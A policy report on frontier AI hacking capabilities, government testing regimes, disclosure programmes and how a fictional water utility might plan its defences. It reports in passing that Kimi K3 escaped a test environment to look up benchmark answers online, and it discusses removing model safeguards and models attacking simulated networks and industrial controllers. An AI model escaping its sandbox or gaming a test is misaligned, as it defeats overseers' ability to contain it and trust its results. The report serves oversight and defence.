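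Moonshot's choice also does little to limit attackers while other developers choose differently. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Someone with enough computing power could also restore some of K3.1 Pro's lost ability by training it further on public security material.

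These figures come from Moonshot's own test. AISI's December results can't confirm them because AISI didn't test exploit writing, the skill that Moonshot tried to reduce and that had been K3's weakest.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that closed models released at least three months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro. It believes open weights also help defenders, for example when they check old code that nobody has reviewed for security. If other open-weight developers adopted the same rule, open models would probably continue to trail closed ones. But the rule sets no upper limit on ability, since an open model could match any closed model after enough time.

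### What could change the delay

**Copying from closed models.** Developers can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), submitted to Congress, says that distillation transfers the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The technical point is sound, though Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models being copied and so have a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

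Safeguards might also limit what a student model can learn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weak at writing exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would leave few such answers to copy. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Safeguards can't be relied on to preserve the delay, because only three months later K3.1 Pro scored more than twice what K3 had on Moonshot's exploit test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more late-stage training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model can improve through practice without a teacher's answers.

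**Chip controls.** That extra training needed a lot of computing power, so restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China could lengthen the delay, if they work. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the controls had not fully kept such chips from the company. Chip controls also have no effect on weights that are already public.

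A free model still needs expensive hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte chips. A state hacking team could afford that, but most criminals would have to rent the machines or pay a company that hosts the model, and either supplier might notice misuse. As hardware gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to run such a model privately. Lower costs also let attackers make more attempts and use more text in each, which improves results even with an old model.

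Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have its capabilities immediately, and so would everyone else if the thief published the files. The theft could happen before release, since developers test checkpoints weeks earlier. An average delay based on past releases does not account for theft.

The delay also depends on how fast closed developers advance. It would grow if they made another jump like the one in spring 2026 and open models took longer to repeat it. A slowdown at the frontier would let open models catch up. AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027, but it doesn't know whether the delay will stay the same.

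### Testing a model after its release

If a developer doesn't offer early access, outsiders can begin testing only when the model becomes available to customers or its weights are published. Moonshot offers its models to customers first, which gave testers 11 days with K3 before the planned publication of its weights, and 12 days with K3.1 Pro. The joint assessment of K3 took place within those 11 days, but the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests.

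Once a model's weights are public, testers no longer need the developer's cooperation. Irregular, for example, ran K3 on its own machines. Testers can also remove the model's refusals or train it further to see what an attacker might get out of it, and they can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

Tests after release can also show how much attention a model deserves. When CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the model solved 40% of the Cybench hacking puzzles, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also found that, a month after release, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage. This suggests that the model was not yet widely used, but it doesn't make the model safe, since a capable attacker needs only one copy.

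Defenders can use these tests to learn which protections still work and whether a developer's claims were accurate, but no one can use them to repair the copies already in use. Constantin mentions that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI could shut down the prototype behind its own accident, but Moonshot can only change the next version of K3.

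## Government testing programmes and their powers

No government can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and withdrawing a closed model doesn't undo the attacks it has already helped with. A government that wants to prevent harm therefore has to act on test results before release. American and British officials test many models at that stage, but their testing programmes don't give them the power to stop a release.

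### Three voluntary arrangements in the United States

| Arrangement | Who tests | Time before release | What is secret | Power to delay a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | CAISI, with officials from other agencies | No period announced | Some tests take place in classified settings | None announced |
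| Executive order of June 2026 and the framework completed in August | Federal agencies; the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | The benchmarks are classified and the thresholds undisclosed | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An outside auditor working with each company | No period announced | Audit reports go to a committee of the company's board | None announced |

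CAISI signed its first two agreements when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on leading models not yet released. But the agreements also cover testing after release, and NIST gives no breakdown, so the number of hacking tests before release could be much smaller.

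NIST expects the agreements to lead to information sharing, voluntary product improvements and a better understanding of AI within government. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and other officials, but the developer decides what to do. NIST's announcement mentions no arrangement for warning the operators of critical infrastructure.

### What the June order allows

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the tests. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order doesn't mention CAISI itself, which NIST had described a month earlier as the industry's main contact in government.

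The 30 days are counted back from the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", so in a staged release the government could have it much more than 30 days before ordinary customers do. But the order allows "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer only two days. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. A full 30-day review starting that day would have ended on 6 September, three days after the release.

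*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the order matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests because it creates institutions, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. This is a fair point, since a later law could make the tests compulsory without first having to build a testing system. For now, developers decide whether a review takes place, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

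Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Staff-level talks with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed, but CADE notes that the White House hadn't confirmed whether any of them would take part or explained what would happen after an alarming result.

The order does more for operators in its sections on defence. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But agencies are to share test results with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which leaves out operators. An American utility like the fictional Tarn Valley Water might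 receive a patch without learning how the model behaved in testing.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Auditors can confirm that a company follows its own controls without measuring how well its model can attack a water plant.

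Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. The accord acknowledges that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so self-policing can delay a release, but only when the company chooses to.

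Trump announced a task force on 4 October and named it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon. Clayton said a report on the technology's risks and opportunities was due within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, adds that the report will cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations on what agencies can do with their existing powers will follow, so they seem unlikely to include a new power to block releases.

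The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, but CISA, the agency closest to the operators, was "nowhere to be seen" in the announcement (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that without it the task force could stumble in its work with operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

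CISA may be contributing in private, and the June order still gives it several jobs. But it is also short of staff, which a seat on the task force wouldn't fix. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is spending a year reviewing its services while it rebuilds after staffing cuts.

The government also needs information from operators. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that by mid-November the task force had discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Testers could use such reports to check whether they are measuring the steps that attackers want help with. But the law that protects companies from some of the legal risks of sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

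### The British route

AISI belongs to the UK's science and technology department, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI isn't a regulator and has no legal right to see a model. Anthropic reportedly refused it access twice within a month.

When AISI does get access, it can tell the developer what it found, pass the results to the NCSC and publish a report. The NCSC can combine the results with secret intelligence and victims' reports. It then gives operators advice they can follow without knowing anything about a particular model, such as its December call to patch within hours. NCSC staff can also judge what it means when a model succeeds on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, because the NCSC helped to review the network's design.

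British operators can therefore read both AISI's evidence and the NCSC's advice, which is more than the American framework offers. But they have to connect the two themselves, because AISI describes what a model did to a fictional research company and the NCSC advises organisations of every kind. A water engineer, for example, still has to work out which of the plant's protections the model would have defeated.

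Relying on developers' consent also gives AISI a reason to avoid embarrassing them. It hasn't obviously done so, since its incident report on Mythos 5 was unflattering to both Anthropic and AISI. A bigger practical problem is the short time between testing and release. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so even an immediate warning would have given operators only four days' notice.

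### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

"Cyber offence" is one of four risks that the code requires its signatories to assess. It covers the risk that a model will make large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, easier for beginners or more damaging when experts carry them out. Signatories have to test the model and report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. They normally also have to use independent outside evaluators, unless, for example, they can't find qualified ones. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the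 developer must send a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement.

The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine those that refuse. The American and British programmes have no power this strong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is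 an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release.

The law defines a cyber catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal guided a model through every stage of an attack on Tarn Valley, and the town had no safe water for a week but nobody died, the attack would probably fall outside the definition.

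The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so these duties would not apply to a model trained with fewer, however well it could hack.

### How a warning can fail to reach a utility

Suppose that federal testers working under the June order discover that an unreleased model can reprogram the make of controller that runs Tarn Valley's pumps. The utility could still miss the warning, or the testers might never have made the discovery, for any of these reasons:

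1. The developer doesn't submit the model. It has no duty to, and a foreign open-weight developer may have no wish to.
2. The tests don't include controllers. The classified benchmarks may cover them, but outsiders can't check.
3. The result stays secret. Nobody at Tarn Valley has a security clearance, so an official has to write a version that the staff are allowed to read.
4. No agency passes it on. CISA is the natural choice, but the order doesn't tell it to send test results to operators.
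5. The warning is too vague. Officials may leave out the make of controller because naming it would also help attackers, and the manager then can't tell that the warning applies to Tarn Valley.
6. The one employee who looks after the computers doesn't read it, or reads it too late.

Delays can keep a warning from being used in time even if every agency does its job. If testers have the full 30 days, make the discovery on day 10, and need ten more days to clear an unclassified warning, ten days remain before trusted partners get the model. If Tarn Valley installs updates every 30 days, there is only a one-in-three chance that its next scheduled update falls within those ten days.

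### Should tests be compulsory?

The administration's main argument against compulsory rules is that they would slow American developers down. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejected the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September. A technical argument for voluntary agreements is that a law naming a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench within months of the benchmark's publication. NIST says it drafted its agreements to be flexible for this reason.

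The refusals are the first argument for making testing compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups argued in an open letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, and cited the summer's testing accidents as evidence.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, have made a similar request to the White House. They wrote to Clayton and to the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports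 that they asked for mandatory federal safety standards, independent testing, stricter checks on whether models can escape a test environment, and more use of AI in defence. On 17 November they appealed again, for "immediate action" to protect infrastructure, banks and software, according to Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

Cantwell had published her own plan a week before the October letter, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the role it gives federal testers. Stiffler (2026) notes in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that one of the plan's six principles is continuous independent testing. Continuous testing would fix a weakness of pre-release testing, because better software and bigger token budgets can make a model more dangerous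 months after its only official test.

Congress came closest to creating a blocking power in September, when Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have let the federal government stop unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which could have ended California's reporting duties. Campaign groups wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could add to.

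Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September. The same day, as the companies signed the White House accord, Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked a separate AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, explains that Warner had asked for unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to block the bill.

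Amodei went further than the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training, which could stop a dangerous model before anyone could steal it. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait applies to AI research inside the company, so it wouldn't guarantee operators 60 days' notice of a release.

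### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing large companies of asking for rules that mainly burden their competitors. The task force's charter lists "regulatory capture" among the things the group should prevent.

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If the required tests cost $2 million per model (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 10%. California exempts small companies from some of its duties, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's hacking ability would be fairer, since a start-up whose model couldn't attack anything important would need only a cheap first check.

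Anthropic might well gain from Amodei's plan, so lawmakers have good reason to get advice on the details from someone else, but the tests could still protect people. A more serious objection is that American rules can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, and attackers already favour open models.

### Secret results and independent testers

A classified benchmark is unlikely to end up in a model's training data, and it doesn't give criminals a working attack on a controller that nobody can patch. But if the threshold is also secret, outsiders can't check that the NSA treats every developer alike or that it tests for the harms operators fear. Devin Lynch, the former White House official quoted earlier, wrote on LinkedIn that CAISI should publish what it is testing for, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

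Testers can publish some of their findings and withhold the rest. AISI described Zero Energy's defences, the models' success rates and its own router mistake without releasing attack instructions. An American agency could do the same for a simulated water plant, and Tarn Valley's engineer could then compare the simulation with the real plant.

The choice between government agencies and independent bodies is harder. Agencies can use secret intelligence about attackers and don't need developers as customers, but their priorities can change with the government, as CAISI's did when it renegotiated its agreements. Private auditors are further from politics, but they may depend on the companies they audit for fees or access. Even METR, which took no payment, let Anthropic edit its summary on Mythos 5.2. The summer's accidents are no reason to prefer either, since AISI ran one of the tests that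 went wrong and the private firm Irregular built the faulty environment used in Anthropic's.

As a compromise, agencies could set the tests, have accredited private firms run them, and repeat a sample themselves. Operators would benefit more if the law also required anyone who found a threat to their equipment to warn them. None of the American, EU or Californian rules described here clearly imposes that duty.

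## Early access for defenders and disclosure of flaws

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can act without waiting for an agency to pass on a warning. It can report the flaws the model finds to the makers of the affected software, and it can give them access to the model. Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

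### Project Glasswing

Tests showed that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in every major operating system and browser, nearly always without human guidance. One was in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful developers, so the makers of important software should search their code for flaws before then.

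Eleven large organisations joined at the launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 others got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

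Few of these first partners ran physical infrastructure. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, this time including power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Tarn Valley Water, the fictional utility, serves 30,000, so it would have had little chance of being included. But many of the new partners were suppliers whose software other organisations use, so the utility could still benefit if the maker of its gateway were among them.

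Ten days after the expansion, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so at least one British body had access within weeks. But a foreign utility that relied on such a model to check its code could have lost access over a weekend.

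By October, Anthropic was reporting that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure counts all verified flaws the partners reported, whether or not they have been fixed. Anthropic believes the true number is much higher because only some partners answered its survey.

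### Reported and repaired

The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic searches for flaws itself. Six outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic normally keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update.

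Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded Anthropic's totals for reports and patches in May. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the later totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In those 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 new reports and learned of 532 new patches, about one patch for every six or seven reports. At that pace, the 4,458 reports without a known patch would take nearly four years to clear. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are false alarms or duplicates and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But about 4,100 other findings that the outside firms had confirmed apparently hadn't reached maintainers through that route.

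Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's Claude Security searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

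Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the programme's most persistent critic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Eighteen flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

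VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed in November, not 629, and more than 1,600 as duplicates. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as a failure, and they are wasted work. But if other researchers had found and fixed the same flaws, users are safer than the low count of fixes suggests. In that case, people without Anthropic's help are also finding these flaws, so attackers could be too.

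Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had nine still to assess. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the curl reports came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers, and the outside firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. The curl result is still more relevant to volunteer maintainers with little time to check reports.

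VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have patched them in time. The low figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because attackers never exploit most published flaws, regardless of who finds them.

### Access in tiers

In August Anthropic began to let defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes security products that run the model and return only a fixed type of result, such as a list of suggested patches. Teams that protect hospitals and utilities use these products. This is probably the most realistic way for a utility like Tarn Valley to benefit from the model, if it can afford such a product and someone has time to act on the list.

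In October Anthropic reorganised direct access into three tiers for organisations that apply and qualify. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a customer's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and the Glasswing partners moved into it.

Anthropic tested the first two tiers on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, using Claude Opus 5.5. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. At that tier, protection against misuse depends heavily on the vetting. A criminal who took over an approved company's account would get the same help as the company until Anthropic noticed.

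OpenAI's trusted-access programme, Daybreak Blue, makes a similar trade-off. Security researchers who pass its identity and purpose checks can use GPT-6 Astra to write working exploits that prove a flaw is real. The ordinary safeguards nearly always prevent this.

### Governments search their own systems

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

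The staff tried three methods: asking a model to review the source code, letting an agent attack the copy by itself, and having a security researcher direct a model while approving each action. Code review was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through many reports of supposedly serious flaws. Some of these were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the system already guarded against some others.

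Both attack methods revealed a way to impersonate other users that nobody at AISI had known about. The attack took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

The copy had the same alarms as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system reported none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials and unexpected network traffic. These results give a little evidence about whether defenders could detect an agent on a real cloud system, which AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, could not provide because nobody was monitoring it. AISI doesn't say whether its staff would have responded in time.

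The British government ran a larger search. At weekly events, teams from nine departments used frontier models to check their departments' public code and recorded 407 findings. Muncaster reports that the tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One team had a model check the results of ordinary scanning tools, and another built a six-stage process in which each stage challenged the one before.

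In October the minister for AI told Parliament that two pilot programmes, together known as Project Dromos, had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that departments had fixed all the critical flaws, that officials saw no sign that anyone had exploited them, and that the government was spending another £24 million to extend the programme. One flaw might have let an outsider run code on a government digital service that officials didn't name.

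The total, about two and a half flaws per repository, is a poor guide to how exposed the departments were, because the government hasn't broken it down by severity or department. Dromos does show, as Glasswing's open-source figures cannot, that an organisation that searches its own code can also decide what to fix first and then fix it.

### Discoveries about encryption

Hacking tests mostly look for mistakes in programs or networks. A model can also find a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, which would affect even correctly written programs. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

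The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two American standards built on lattices. The group expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new methods. NIST, which sets the standards, said three days later that it remained confident in them.

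The authorities were much more secretive about a second set of discoveries, which concern cryptography now in use. The details remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports the NCSC's statement that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's papers. US officials urged organisations to replace the affected methods faster but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

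Secrecy is easier to defend for a mathematical weakness in encryption than for an ordinary flaw, because nobody can patch it quickly and organisations may need years to change every system that relies on the old method. But an operator who knows only that the switch is urgent can't tell which system to change first. At Tarn Valley the urgency would apply to the login gateway but not to the old controllers, which accept any command they receive and so have no encryption to break.

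### The PHP emergency

Reporting a flaw privately to developers protects users only while the flaw stays secret. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and in October 2026 they reported two critical flaws to its developers. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Website owners had to install the fixes while attackers were already looking for the flaws.

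Many owners feared that attackers with AI would win that race. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

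The outcome was better than many had feared, though nobody knows how much of that was due to fast patching and how much to slow attackers. Not everyone can take the precaution the BBC took. Tarn Valley could switch off its billing website for a few days, but not its treatment plant.

### Equipment that no programme reaches

The disclosure programmes have found flaws that matter to infrastructure. Anthropic's published list includes a serious flaw in open62541, free software that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and another in DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health records. Mythos Preview also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices.

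The maintainers of wolfSSL have repaired that flaw. To fix a device already in use, its maker must build the corrected library into its own software and publish an update, which the owner must then install. If the maker of Tarn Valley's controllers has gone out of business, no update will come, and attackers can learn from the published details about a flaw that will remain in those controllers.

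Most controllers also run software that their makers keep private. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers such software only where Anthropic has permission to study it. This legal limit is sensible, but it leaves out the equipment whose makers are least interested in security.

### Is it right to restrict a model?

Anthropic argued for holding back Mythos Preview because no developer had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse and defenders needed time. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. GPT-5.5 had already come close within a month of Glasswing's launch, though it was a closed model with its own safeguards. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download in early November. Defenders had about seven months before that release,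 during which they found a great many flaws and repaired some of them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that outsiders have to take the results on trust. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has partly answered the first complaint by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can use the fingerprints to check later that the company hasn't changed the details of a finding, but not to check that the finding is serious, or even real. In November the fingerprints covered 7,349 of the 37,966 findings.

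Both British exercises support his second point. The government teams found that many models were similarly good at scanning code, and every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. The models differed much more in their ability to write exploits, as Anthropic's Firefox test had shown. A defender can do a lot with a model that only finds flaws, whereas an attacker needs the exploit. Restricting a model like Mythos Preview therefore probably hindered attackers more than it hindered most defenders, which is a better argument for the policy than the number of flaws found.

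It doesn't remove the unfairness. The first places went to some of the world's richest companies, while a small utility had to wait for its suppliers to pass on the benefits. Strict filters can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators discovered while AI agents were inside their systems. Releasing the model to everyone would have given small defenders access at once, but also criminals, and Tarn Valley's only IT employee could hardly have made as much use of it as a ransomware gang.

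Extra time is valuable only if people use it to install patches. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, aims at that problem, but it provides credits for using Claude, not wages for maintainers. Models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use them for this. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written code can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to check the patches.

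According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the advantage is likely to shift, if attackers and defenders end up with comparable tools, to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insider access and operations against physical equipment. Small utilities would then be most exposed through their physical equipment, which these programmes have examined least.

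## Using test results in an operator's defence plan

Tarn Valley Water, the invented utility, has no early access to a frontier model, and the disclosure programmes barely cover its controllers. Its manager can still use published test results, because every defence plan depends on guesses about attackers. The manager has guessed how soon they can exploit a new flaw, how fast they spread, what they could do at the plant, and whether they would target a small town. A test result matters to the utility if it changes one of these guesses enough to change what the utility does.

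### From a test result to a planning assumption

| Kind of result | What it helps to estimate | Tarn Valley's old assumption | New assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit tests | Time between a patch and the first attacks on the flaw | About three weeks | A day or less |
| Simulated company networks | Time between a break-in and control of the office | Weeks | 15 hours, perhaps five |
| Tests on industrial controllers | What an intruder can do after reaching the plant | Very little without an engineer | Enough to disturb a simple process |
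| Cost per attack | Whether small targets are worth attacking | No | Yes |

The exploit results need the most care. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Those flaws were in a browser component, and the score may include partial credit, so 39% isn't the chance that the model could exploit a new flaw in Tarn Valley's gateway. The manager should expect attackers to turn some, but not all, new patches into exploits quickly. Nobody at the utility can tell which ones, so the patching deadline has to be short for every serious flaw in an internet-facing system. A server that only the office can reach can wait longer.

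Results from simulated networks determine how quickly someone has to respond to an intruder. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, is better protected than Tarn Valley's office, so the models probably took longer there than they would at the utility. According to Thesis9, the models also had no internet access during the attack, which may have slowed them down.

Tests on controllers affect how strictly an operator should separate the plant's systems from the office's, and how well staff must be able to run the plant by hand. In PLCBench, which tests models on real controllers, GPT-5.5 reached the harmful state in 38 of 48 attempts. Tarn Valley has only a few tanks and pumps, so it should stop assuming that an intruder wouldn't know how to cause harm. A large chemical plant has less reason to drop that assumption.

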